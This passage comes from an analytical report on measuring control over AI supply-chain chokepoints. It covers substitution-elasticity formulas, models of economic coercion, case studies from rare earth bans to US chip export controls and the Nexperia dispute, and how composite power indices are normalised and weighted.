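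China is missing from that list, and the study says that its initial results underweight China's structural importance and need more validation. This may be because China exports so many products to so many countries that no part of its export pattern looks unusual. But a measure of chokepoint control should easily pick out China because of its share of rare earth refining, so the rankings of less familiar suppliers deserve little confidence yet. The study also notes that trade data describe past choices. The data look the same whether a buyer has no alternative to its supplier or has just never had a reason to switch.

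### The loss from being cut off

A more direct approach is to estimate how much worse off a buyer would be without the supplier. This requires the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher when buyers can more easily replace one supplier's products with another's. If one supplier's price rises by 1 percent relative to the others', buyers reduce the quantity they buy from it by about σ percent relative to the rest.

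Economists usually assume that σ is constant. The cost of one unit of the combined input is then

P = (a₁p₁^(1−σ) + a₂p₂^(1−σ) + …)^(1/(1−σ))

where p₁ is the first supplier's price and a₁ reflects how useful its product is. Each supplier's share of the buyer's spending equals its own term divided by the sum of all the terms. Removing a supplier with share *s* therefore cuts the sum to (1 − s) times its old value, and the cost of the input rises by the factor

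(1 − s)^(−1/(σ−1))

With σ = 3, losing a supplier with 85 percent of spending multiplies the cost by 0.15^(−1/2), or about 2.6. At 95 percent the factor is about 4.5. The extra cost of losing the supplier more than doubles, from 1.6 to 3.5 times the original price, because the remaining suppliers' share falls by two thirds, from 15 to 5 percent.

| Supplier's share of spending | σ = 1.78 | σ = 3 | σ = 6 |
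|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 85% | 11.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 46.6 | 4.5 | 1.8 |

Unlike the HHI, the formula can distinguish wafer handlers from true chokepoints. If buyers can easily switch between makers of wafer handlers, so that σ is 6, losing Japan's 88 percent share would raise the cost by about half. If σ were 1.78, the same loss would multiply the cost by 15.

The formula also shows why suppliers gain so much from acting together. If σ is 3 for HBM, losing SK hynix would raise a buyer's costs by 41 percent and losing Samsung would raise them by 22 percent, but losing both would raise them by 137 percent. These figures are probably too low, because the formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell as much as the buyer wants at the old price. Micron, with 18 percent of the market, couldn't replace the other two.

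The formula fails for ASML's EUV scanners. ASML has 100 percent of the market, so the formula gives an infinite cost of losing it, which only restates that no other company makes the machine. To get a usable figure, the analyst has to widen the market to include deep ultraviolet scanners, and the result then depends on how well those can replace EUV scanners.

### American finance and Chinese goods

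Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, use the same expression for the cost of a country's imports when a powerful country withholds its own products. They then build it into a fuller measure, because the target can also turn to its own producers, and because a costly input matters little if the target spends little on it. For each sector, in simplified notation, the loss of profits is

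loss = [β ÷ (1 − β)] × w × [1 ÷ (1 − η)] × ln(1 − f + f × (1 − s)^((η−1)/(σ−1)))

Here *w* is the sector's share of the target country's spending, *f* is the foreign share of that sector, *s* is the powerful country's share of the foreign part, and η is the elasticity of substitution between home and foreign products. The parameter β, set at 0.8, governs how output grows with inputs. If the target has no producers of its own (f = 1), everything after *w* reduces to the logarithm of (1 − s)^(−1/(σ−1)), so the short formula is a special case of the longer one.

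The estimated harm is much smaller once the formula includes home producers and the small share of spending that goes to the input. In an average country, finance takes 5 percent of spending, and 17 percent of that goes to foreign suppliers. Clayton and colleagues set σ at 1.78 for finance and η at half of that. With these values, losing foreign suppliers that hold 85 percent of the foreign part would cost firms about 9 percent of their profits, and losing suppliers with 95 percent would cost about 16 percent. Under the short formula, the cost of the input rose to 11 times its old level in the first case and 47 times in the second. In Clayton and colleagues' own model, then, an average target's loss is about two fifths smaller at 85 percent than at 95, which is a large drop but leaves most of the leverage in place. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, their paper, puts it more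 strongly, saying that at 85 percent the powerful country's leverage "dissipates rapidly".

The estimates for 2019 assume that the United States or China stops selling to one country at a time. Losses are given as percentages of firms' profits, not of GDP. Profits make up about a fifth of income in the model, so the losses would be much smaller as percentages of GDP.

| Target | Loss if the US stops selling | Of which finance | Loss if China stops selling | Of which finance |
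|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 13.8 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 6.5 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Singapore | 6.2 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| United Kingdom | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| South Korea | 2.4 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Vietnam | 1.4 | 0.3 | 6.8 | 0.1 |

Clayton and colleagues conclude that American power relies on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing. Their claim about China is well supported. Finance makes up about 9 percent of China's total power across the 36 countries in their list, and more than half of that comes from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. However, the non-financial part of the total covers all goods and other services, not just manufacturing. Their claim about the United States needs qualifying. Finance accounts for about a third of total American power, a large share for a sector that makes up so little of spending, but it accounts for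 more than half in only four countries: the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, Thailand and Romania.

Finance is a stronger source of power when America's allies join in. The United States provides an average of 22 percent of other countries' foreign financial services, while a coalition with the euro area, the United Kingdom, Japan and other partners provides 78 percent. For the average country described above, the loss rises from about 1 percent of profits to about 7 percent. The coalition has more than six times as much power over finance as the United States alone, though its share is 3.5 times as large.

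The effect also works in reverse. After invading Crimea in 2014, Russia began building its own financial messaging system and using other suppliers. In Clayton and colleagues' preferred data, the coalition's share of Russia's foreign financial services fell from about 93 percent before 2014 to about 84 percent afterward. Russia also spent less on foreign finance, and the coalition's estimated financial power over it roughly halved. However, the data are poor, and another standard source shows the share roughly unchanged.

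Estimates of σ add even more uncertainty. Clayton and colleagues repeat their calculation with two published sets of elasticities, which give σ for motor vehicles as 2.0 and 9.7. By the short formula, losing a supplier with 85 percent of the market would make vehicles 6.5 times as expensive with the lower value but only 24 percent more expensive with the higher one. This choice of σ affects the result far more than whether the supplier's share is 80 or 90 percent. The elasticity also depends on how long buyers have to adjust. A factory that can't replace a part within a week may find several substitutes within three years. The paper's estimates apply to the medium run, so they understate the damage from a sudden cut-off.

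The main estimates also can't measure dependence on chips, because they combine all goods and non-financial services into one sector. A country's dependence on EUV scanners can't be separated from its spending on food, clothing and everything else in that sector. Clayton and colleagues point out that finer categories would reveal chokepoints in semiconductors and rare earths, but that reliable elasticities and domestic output figures are hard to find at that level. For now, anyone scoring power over AI has to choose σ for each input by judgement, and should publish the results for a high and a low value of σ.

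### The cost of refusing to sell

A supplier that cuts off a customer also loses sales. Harsanyi's point that power depends on the cost to the actor who uses it applies here, but the measures above leave this cost out. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) includes it. The paper simulates the end of all trade between each pair of 80 economies, 3,160 cases in total, and compares the losses on the two sides.

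In the model, prices stay fixed in the short run. A buyer that loses a supplier turns to its other suppliers of the same product in proportion to what it already buys from them, and a seller that loses a customer does the same with its other customers. These shifts don't replace all of the lost trade. If a typical pair of countries stopped trading, one would lose more than four times as large a share of its economy as the other. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity if trade with the United States ended, while the United States would lose about 1 percent or less in either case. Most of the difference comes from size, because the same loss in dollars is a smaller share of a larger economy.

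Bhattathiripad and Veetil find the United States stronger than all 79 of its partners, including China. In Clayton and colleagues' tables, China has the advantage, because losing American products would cost Chinese firms 0.6 percent of their profits, while losing Chinese products would cost American firms 1.0 percent. The two results differ partly because Clayton and colleagues count only lost inputs. China sells far more to the United States than it buys from it, so a measure that also counts lost customers makes China look weaker. If American allies also withheld their products, Clayton and colleagues estimate that China's loss would rise to 4.2 percent, while China and its partners could impose a loss of 1.1 percent on the United States.

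A chokepoint score should probably measure the loss of customers separately from the loss of suppliers. A country that depends on another's customers can often find new ones by cutting its prices, whereas a chip maker without EUV scanners can't get them at any price. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks, and the Impact of Globalization* (2025) shows that two countries can also each hold a chokepoint over the other through different supply chains. China's rare earths and the coalition's chipmaking machines are an example. A single figure for the balance between them might be close to zero, suggesting that neither side has much power, even though each could do the other great harm.

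A researcher has to read export laws and contracts to judge who can deny others access, because data on trade and losses don't show this. For instance, the American coalition's power over finance depends partly on SWIFT, a bank messaging system run by a Belgian cooperative, so the United States needs Europe's help to shut a country out of it. Crediting the United States with the whole coalition's 78 percent means assuming that Europe will always help.

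It is also hard to observe how often suppliers use this ability, because the most effective threats never have to be carried out. Clayton and colleagues have used large language models to search companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports for mentions of sanctions, tariffs and export controls, including some that governments had only threatened. Many Western companies said they had complied with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. Such statements are some of the best available evidence of power in Dahl's sense, since they describe companies doing what they would not otherwise have done. They are likely to be incomplete, though, because a company that has given in to a foreign government has good reasons not to tell its shareholders.

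## What happened when chokepoints were used

Market shares and cut-off formulas predict how much a buyer would lose if a supplier stopped selling. Five disputes since 2010 test these predictions. These disputes probably overrepresent targets that were willing to hold out, because when a target gives in to a threat, there is no cut-off to study.

### Japan as target and as supplier

In September 2010 the Japanese coast guard arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with its vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims. China then supplied about 90 percent of Japan's rare earths. Inomata and colleagues write that China banned these exports to Japan over the arrest, which hurt Japanese companies' production of magnets and their sales to the United States and Europe. Japan released the captain on 24 September.

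Nobody outside the Japanese government can say how much the rare earths contributed to Japan's decision. China denied that there was a ban, and reports of one had reached the press only a day or two before the release. Beijing had also suspended high-level talks and detained several Japanese employees of a construction company. Shipments didn't return to normal until November, long after Japan had given way. Chinese producers gained at first because world prices soared, but the high prices also paid for new mines elsewhere.

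In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each export to South Korea of three materials used to make chips and screens: photoresists (light-sensitive coatings), hydrogen fluoride (for etching and cleaning) and fluorinated polyimide (a film for flexible screens). Japan provided about 93 percent of South Korea's imported photoresists and about 42 percent of its hydrogen fluoride. Estimates for the polyimide vary widely, depending on which films are counted. The Japanese government cited weak South Korean export controls and made no formal demand. But South Korean courts had recently ordered Japanese companies to compensate victims of wartime forced labour, and most South Koreans saw the licence requirement as retaliation.

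South Korea didn't give way on the court rulings. It complained to the World Trade Organization, removed Japan from its list of trusted trading partners and subsidised domestic materials, while consumers boycotted Japanese beer and cars. No major chip factory had to stop production. Japan kept approving photoresist shipments, and chip makers found other sources of hydrogen fluoride, which left the Japanese companies that had sold it with much of the lasting cost. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed to compensate the victims through a South Korean foundation. The change of government explains South Korea's concession better than the shortage of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, which the country had already largely replaced.

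### American chips for China

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) describes the controls as a strategy of attrition, intended to contain China's technology. Washington didn't demand that Beijing change any policy.

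Chinese companies responded by buying weaker Nvidia chips that the rules still allowed, turning to domestic suppliers such as Huawei, and renting computing power abroad. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports an estimate that foreign data centres supply roughly 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, had expected this rented capacity to grow from about 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

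In November 2026 BIS, the US agency that runs export controls, announced a rule to close this route (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to provide companies headquartered in China with "significant" computing power from advanced American chips. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is a qualifying American company.

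The rule took effect on 19 November. Tencent warned that its next generation of AI models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba warned that it might scale back its data centre plans. Bankers paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Chinese factories can't make up the shortfall soon, because SMIC, the country's top chip manufacturer, is running at 98 percent of capacity, and some buyers must wait more than a year. The controls have made AI development in China slower and more expensive, but they haven't stopped it.

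The American side has lost sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments and has no current plans to resume them.

### China's rare earth controls of 2025

In April 2025 China answered President Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets. Within weeks Ford ran short of magnets and temporarily closed the factory that makes its Explorer. The defence company Raytheon had to look for new supplies of a mineral used in its Tomahawk missiles. The United States agreed to scale back its tariffs in exchange for relief from the licensing rules.

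A few months later the US Commerce Department tightened its own export rules. China then announced far wider controls, which would also have covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. According to Fishman, the United States withdrew its new rules and began to ease restrictions on Nvidia's chips. This is the clearest success of the five because China had got the United States to change policy twice in one year.

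The difference in cost helps explain it. Fishman compares China's $3.4 billion of rare earth and magnet exports in 2024 with an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey. They calculated that the United States would lose 2.2 percent of GDP, or more than $600 billion, if it lost 30 percent of its neodymium. The comparison is rough, because neodymium wasn't on China's list, although many magnets that contain it also contain dysprosium or terbium. But even a loss a tenth as large would be almost eighteen times China's revenue from these exports.

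In November 2025, China suspended the October controls for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, while the two governments negotiate a trade deal. The April licences remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). A separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is also suspended until 27 January, but Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that China's ban on exports to American military users still applies. These short extensions let China keep threatening to restore the restrictions throughout the talks.

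### Nexperia

In late September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a chip company owned by China's Wingtech, on national security grounds. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. A screen based on market share would probably have missed Nexperia, because it makes cheap, simple chips and has several competitors. But carmakers have to test a replacement part before they can use it, and about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments came from its plant in Dongguan, according to the head of its Chinese unit (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*).

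The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, and China eased the export ban. Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia, because a court in Amsterdam had separately taken it away. Nexperia's European side, which made most of the silicon wafers that the Dongguan plant cut up and packaged, had stopped sending them. The Chinese unit found other wafers and resumed work, and the European side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

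By November 2026 Nexperia had in effect split in two. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) describes a Dutch ruling of 11 November that forbids Wingtech to obstruct Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. A court in Dongguan had frozen 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets in August. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the Dutch ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Nexperia is also suing Wingtech for $2 billion, alleging that it built a rival supply chain. Wingtech denies this, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reports that Wingtech's shares have lost more than 70 percent of their value this year.

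### Why similar shares gave different results

China's share of rare earth refining in 2025 was close to Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in 2022 and Japan's share of photoresists in 2019, yet only China won a quick change of policy. One reason is that the suppliers had different aims. A supplier that wants to stop an activity doesn't need the target's consent. If China can't get enough advanced chips, it will train fewer large models whether or not its government gives in. But a supplier that wants to change a policy has to make the target prefer giving in over going without supplies, and convince it that supplies will resume if it gives in.

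The two aims can call for opposite actions. Fishman argues that if the United States wants to deter China from invading Taiwan, it should let China come to depend on American technology and hold the threat of a cutoff in reserve. If it wants to make a successful invasion less likely by weakening China beforehand, it should cut China off now. In Dahl's terms, the two uses share a base but differ in scope, so one figure for chokepoint control can't measure both.

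The loss from a cut-off also changes over time. A carmaker needs new magnets for every car, so a rare earth cut-off hurts within weeks. Chips already in a data centre keep working for years, so a chip cut-off does little harm at first and more later, as competitors elsewhere install better ones. Long-run losses depend on how fast other suppliers can expand. In early 2020 the United States imported about three quarters of its medical masks from China and soon ran out, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. A rare earth mine typically takes nine years to reach production. A builder should therefore estimate the loss for at least two points in time, such as three months and three years after the cut-off.

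The target may also be able to strike back. South Korea had no similarly strong chokepoint over Japan, whereas the United States and China each have several over the other. In 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and nearly destroyed it within weeks. President Xi personally had to ask Trump for a reprieve. In 2025 the United States still had that kind of power over Chinese companies but backed down. Fishman blames a low American tolerance for economic pain. A measure of how much each side can hurt the other doesn't include that tolerance, just as CINC didn't include Hanoi's willingness to keep taking losses.

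When two powers can hurt each other, third countries also affect whether they do. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two powers that sell inputs to each other and compete to sell finished technology to the rest of the world. If their technologies are close substitutes, a third country that one power cuts off can turn to the other. Each power then gains by holding its rival back, even if it loses profitable sales. The two powers do better by trading if their technologies serve different purposes. Under this model, the United States has a reason to deny chips to China even when it isn't demanding anything, since Chinese AI that runs on American chips would give other countries an alternative to American AI.

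### Who holds the power, the company or the government?

ASML owns the technology for EUV scanners and earns the money from them, but it has never delivered one to China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not allowed it. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses ASML to illustrate a powerful country's choice between pressing a company to stop selling and pressing the company's government to forbid the sales.

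Pressing companies one by one works well when each would ignore the effect of its decision on the rest. Every company that drops Huawei's network equipment, for example, makes the equipment a little less useful to the others. A government would take this effect into account and resist harder. The advantage of pressing a government is that it can give orders to companies that the powerful country has no hold over. The United States could threaten one Dutch industry to change what another does.

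Nvidia's H200 chip shows how several actors can each block a sale that none of them can complete alone. TSMC manufactures the chip in Taiwan, Washington licenses its export and Beijing licenses its import. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August 2026, but most of the chips each company could buy under American licences had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, about 600,000 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Nvidia then stopped shipping without explaining why.

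Nvidia has some influence over the rules. Washington eased its policy on the H200 in January 2026 after Huang had lobbied for months. But Fishman attributes the easing to China's rare earth threat, and if he is right, Nvidia may have been mostly lucky. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that in November the new chair of Nvidia's board said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". Nvidia seems to be adapting to government decisions more than making them.

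Ownership mattered even less at Nexperia. Wingtech owned the whole company but lost control of the part that Dutch courts could reach, and the managers the Dutch court appointed lost control of the part in China. A score should therefore credit the ability to deny an input mainly to the governments with authority over the places where companies make it. Those companies should get credit for their profits, whatever influence they have over the rules, and their own ability to refuse a sale.

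### How use wears a chokepoint down

After one cut-off, buyers know that another could happen. Suppose a company saves $100 million a year by using a foreign chip, but would lose $1 billion if the supplier cut it off. If it puts the chance of a cut-off at 2 percent a year, the expected loss is $20 million and it should keep buying the foreign chip. If a cut-off elsewhere raises its estimate to 15 percent, the expected loss is $150 million and it should switch to a domestic supplier, even though the foreign chip is still better and cheaper. Each company that switches also gives the domestic supplier money and experience, which makes switching easier for the next one.

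Buyers that still have access may draw the same lesson. After the United States restricted Russia's access to parts of its financial system in 2014, China launched its own international payment system, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions. Even a small alternative can matter, because a near-monopolist's power falls most with the first few percentage points of market share it loses.

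Shares did fall in most of the cases, but by very different amounts.

| Input and buyer | Supplier's share before | Share later |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese rare earths in Japan | About 90% | About 60% by the late 2010s |
| Japanese photoresists in South Korea | About 93% | About 77% in 2022 |
| Japanese hydrogen fluoride in South Korea | About 42% | About 8% in 2022 |
| Nvidia's AI chips in China | About 95% | 34% in the first half of 2026 |
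| Chinese rare earth refining, worldwide | About 90% | Still about 90% in 2026 |

There is no comparable figure for Nexperia's split, but each half is now building what it used to get from the other. The last row shows that little can change in a year and a half when new plants take longer than that to build.

The denials may not have caused these falls, because some buyers were already looking for substitutes. Japan had adopted a plan to secure its supplies of rare metals in 2009, and China had cut its export quotas for rare earths before the collision in 2010. But the United States, which was not a target of the ban, did far less than Japan to reduce its dependence and still got about 70 percent of its imported rare earths from China in the early 2020s. The evidence that denial caused the fall is stronger for South Korea, whose governments had promoted domestic materials since 2001 without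 displacing Japan in hydrogen fluoride. Imports of the chemical from Japan then collapsed within about a year of the controls. Imports of photoresists, which are much harder to copy, changed far less under the same government and policy.

The Chinese case is the hardest to judge because Beijing had been subsidising a domestic chip industry since 2014 and held back American chips in 2026 even when Washington allowed their sale. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) attributes the 34 percent in the table to the research firm IDC. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in that half-year, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. If IDC's shares count chips, and all 600,000 chips stockpiled in Hong Kong had also entered China in that period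 without displacing other sales, Nvidia's share would have been about 49 percent. By this rough estimate, Beijing's import policy accounts for about a quarter of the fall from 95 percent.

However, that policy isn't independent of the American controls, which had been in place for more than three years when Beijing adopted it. Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, and Clayton and colleagues found that they reported spending more on research in response to the controls. Companies may exaggerate such efforts to please their government. Even so, China would most likely have developed its own AI chips without the controls, but its companies would have bought fewer of them, and later.

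Using a chokepoint doesn't always weaken it, because users who distrust whoever controls it may have no better alternative. After the United States and its allies froze the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, the dollar's share of international payments rose for three years, while the shares of the euro, the pound and the yen fell. Fishman attributes this to the allies having acted together, which made their currencies look as risky as the dollar.

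## Common scales and weights

An index may measure chokepoints by market share, compute in H100 equivalents, and authority in points on a legal scale. Its builder has to convert these measures to a common scale before adding them, and the choice of scale can determine which actor ranks first. The builder also has to choose how much weight to give each dimension.

### Five ways to normalise

Builders mostly use one of five methods to put an indicator on a common scale:

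- Share of total: value ÷ sum of all actors' values
- Min–max: (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)
- Z-score: (value − mean) ÷ standard deviation, which is a typical distance from the mean
- Rank: the actor's place in the order, here rescaled so that first place earns 1 and last place 0
- Fixed anchor: (value − low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor), where the builder sets both anchors in advance

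The table applies all five to the chips of five invented companies, with anchors at 0 and 200,000 chips.

| Company | Chips (thousands) | Share of total | Min–max | Z-score | Rank | Fixed anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Q | 20 | 0.13 | 0.16 | −0.28 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| R | 15 | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.42 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| S | 10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.57 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
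| T | 5 | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.71 | 0.00 | 0.025 |

Shares preserve the ratios between actors. P has five times as many chips as Q, so its score is five times as high. But if P doubled its stock, Q's share would fall from 0.13 to 0.08.

Min–max scaling keeps the relative size of the gaps but not the ratios. T scores zero despite owning 5,000 chips, and P's lead is so large that the other four companies fall in the bottom sixth of the scale. If P doubled its stock, Q's score would halve to 0.08. A common remedy is to take logarithms first, which would raise Q from 0.16 to 0.46. Every doubling then counts the same, so going from 5,000 to 10,000 chips adds as much to a score as going from 50,000 to 100,000. The two increases may not add equally to a company's power, and this probably depends on whether the company is training a frontier model or running a small one.

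Unlike min–max scaling, z-scores give every indicator the same spread. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) caution in *Ratings and rankings* that z-scores may work poorly when a few values are extreme, and that they make years harder to compare if the mean and spread change. The chip example shows the first problem. With only five actors, no z-score calculated this way can exceed 2, so doubling P's stock would barely raise its score, which is already 1.98.

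Ranks are immune to outliers because they ignore the size of the gaps between actors. P's lead over Q is 80,000 chips and Q's lead over R is 5,000, but each counts as one place. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, scores 27 countries and territories out of 100 in its *Asia Power Index* (2026). India comes third, one place behind China and one ahead of Japan, but Makhana Mornings' *Lowy Asia Power Index 2026* (2026) points out that it trails China by 33.1 points and leads Japan by only 1.9. India also rose from ninth to seventh for economic relationships with no visible change in its own score, because most other countries' scores fell.

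With fixed anchors, a change in P's figures doesn't affect Q's score. Li and Yin take their anchors from sources such as international benchmarks and policy goals, and can therefore put parts of China on the same scale as the whole country. The region around Shanghai scores 40.0, compared with 59.4 for the country. But fixed anchors go out of date. If a company's compute grew as fast as the world's total has recently, it would go from a tenth of the upper anchor to the anchor itself in about two years. The builder would then have to cap the company's score, let it exceed the top of the scale, or move the anchor and recalculate every earlier score.

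### When a new actor changes the order

Under min–max scaling, adding an actor to a table can reverse the order of two others. Suppose each actor's score is the average of its scaled values for compute and refined rare earths. A has 10 units of compute and 2 of rare earths, B has 6 and 5, and C has none of either. B scores 0.8 and A scores 0.7. If D joins with no compute and 20 units of rare earths, B's score falls to 0.425 and A's to 0.55, which puts A ahead of B.

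| Actor | Compute, rare earths | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2 | (1.00 + 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.70 | (1.00 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.55 |
| B | 6, 5 | (0.60 + 1.00) ÷ 2 = 0.80 | (0.60 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.425 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 20 | not in the table | (0 + 1.00) ÷ 2 = 0.50 |

A overtakes B when D arrives, although neither has gained or lost anything. D makes the rare earth scale four times as long, so B's advantage there shrinks from 0.60 to 0.15, while A's advantage in compute stays at 0.40.

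Z-scores and shares of the total also reverse the order of A and B. With shares, B leads A by 0.54 to 0.46 at first, but A leads B by 0.35 to 0.28 after D joins. CINC averages shares in this way, so it has the same weakness. In *Measuring National Power*, Kadera and Sorokin (2004) proved mathematically that changes in the comparison group create errors in CINC, as earlier critics had suspected. They then looked for these errors in data on the major powers.

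The group of states being compared changes often. Correlates of War adds Japan to its list of major powers in 1895 and the United States in 1898. In the index of all states, India's independence in 1947 added more than 300 million people to the world total but comparatively little steel. That lowered the score of a country like China, which then depended mainly on population, more than the score of an industrial country.

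These errors matter most for power transition theory, which holds that war becomes more likely when a rising state overtakes the dominant one. Testing the theory requires knowing when one state overtook another. Kadera and Sorokin found that CINC shows some overtakings that never happened, misses others that did, and gets the date or margin of others wrong. It can therefore produce false links between overtaking and war.

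Their remedy, the Geometric Indicator of National Capabilities (GINC), replaces the ordinary average of the shares with a geometric mean. For two components, this is the square root of the product of the two shares. The world totals then cancel out of any comparison between two states:

A's score ÷ B's score = √((10 × 2) ÷ (6 × 5)) ≈ 0.82

D's holdings don't appear in the calculation, so B stays ahead whether or not D is in the table. (D itself would score zero because it has no compute, which is a side effect of multiplying.)

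Whether the reversal is an error depends on what the score is for. If D enters the market with four times B's output of rare earths, buyers who used to depend on B can go elsewhere, and B has lost power over them. But D's arrival may change nothing in a dispute between A and B alone. Kadera and Sorokin therefore recommend GINC for comparing pairs of states, especially when the group changes often. A list of AI companies would change even more often than a list of states, because companies merge and new ones appear every year.

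Fixed anchors also prevent the reversal, but they don't establish which actor should have been ahead. If the builder sets the top of the rare earth scale at 5, B leads, but at 20, A leads, and the order switches at 7.5. The anchors therefore partly determine how much each measure counts, which readers assume the weights alone determine.

### A weight is a rate of exchange

When a score is a weighted sum of several dimensions, the ratio of two weights determines how large a gain in one dimension offsets a loss in the other. The Lowy Institute gives economic capability a weight of 17.5 percent and resilience a weight of 10 percent, so a country that loses one point of economic capability keeps the same overall score if it gains 1.75 points of resilience.

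The rate in real units depends on the scale as well as the weight. In the three-country world of Arden, Belmar and Corvia, CINC gives soldiers and steel a weight of one sixth each. One percent of the world's soldiers is 10,000 people and one percent of its steel is a million tons, so 10,000 soldiers add as much to a country's score as a million tons of steel. If the builder kept the weights but used min–max scaling, a million tons of steel would be equivalent to only 6,000 soldiers. Steel output ranges from 10 to 60 million tons, so a million tons is one fiftieth of that range. Armies range from 200,000 to 500,000 soldiers, and one fiftieth of that range is 6,000.

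Few builders would defend either rate if asked directly. They choose one sixth because no component seems more important than another, which is a different judgement from setting a rate of exchange. Paruolo and colleagues describe a popular procedure that encourages this confusion. Experts each distribute 100 tokens among the indicators, giving more to those they consider more important. The formula then uses the tokens as rates of exchange.

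### Stated weights and actual influence

Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the result with a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, weighting each one third. If the three scores are unrelated, but the variance for publications is seven times that of each of the others, publications account for 78 percent of the variation in the final rating, and teaching and administration for less than 2 percent each.

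The dean could fix this by giving all three indicators the same spread. But suppose that people who teach well also tend to do their administrative work well, with a correlation of 0.7. Teaching and administration then each explain 66 percent of the variation in the rating, while publications explain only 23 percent. (The figures add to more than 100 percent because teaching and administration overlap.) A researcher could fairly complain that publications count for too little, even though each indicator still has a weight of one third.

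To measure this influence in real indices, Paruolo and colleagues ask how much less the index would vary, on average, if one indicator were the same for everyone:

influence = Var(E[y | x]) ÷ Var(y)

Here *y* is the index, *x* is the indicator, and E[y | x] is the average index score of actors with a given value of *x*. The measure runs from 0, when the average score is the same for every value of the indicator, to 1, when the indicator completely determines the score. If the relationship is a straight line, the measure equals the squared correlation between the indicator and the index.

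They applied it to six published indices. In three of them, some of the differences between weight and influence are very large.

| Index | Component | Weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2009 | GDP per person | 33% | 0.84 |
| | Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 |
| | Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 |
| | School enrolment | 11% | 0.81 |
| Times Higher Education university ranking, 2008 | Opinion of employers | 10% | 0.54 |
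| | Teachers per student | 20% | 0.21 |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 2/7 | 0.64 |
| | Sustainable world | 2/7 | 0.06 |

In the Human Development Index, school enrolment had a third of the weight of life expectancy but the same influence. Rich countries tend to have high life expectancy, literacy and school enrolment, so each indicator ranks countries in roughly the same order. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the university ranking, employers' opinions had half the weight of the teaching ratio but more than twice its influence. In the Sustainable Society Index, some components move in opposite directions, so one of the two most heavily weighted components had almost no influence.

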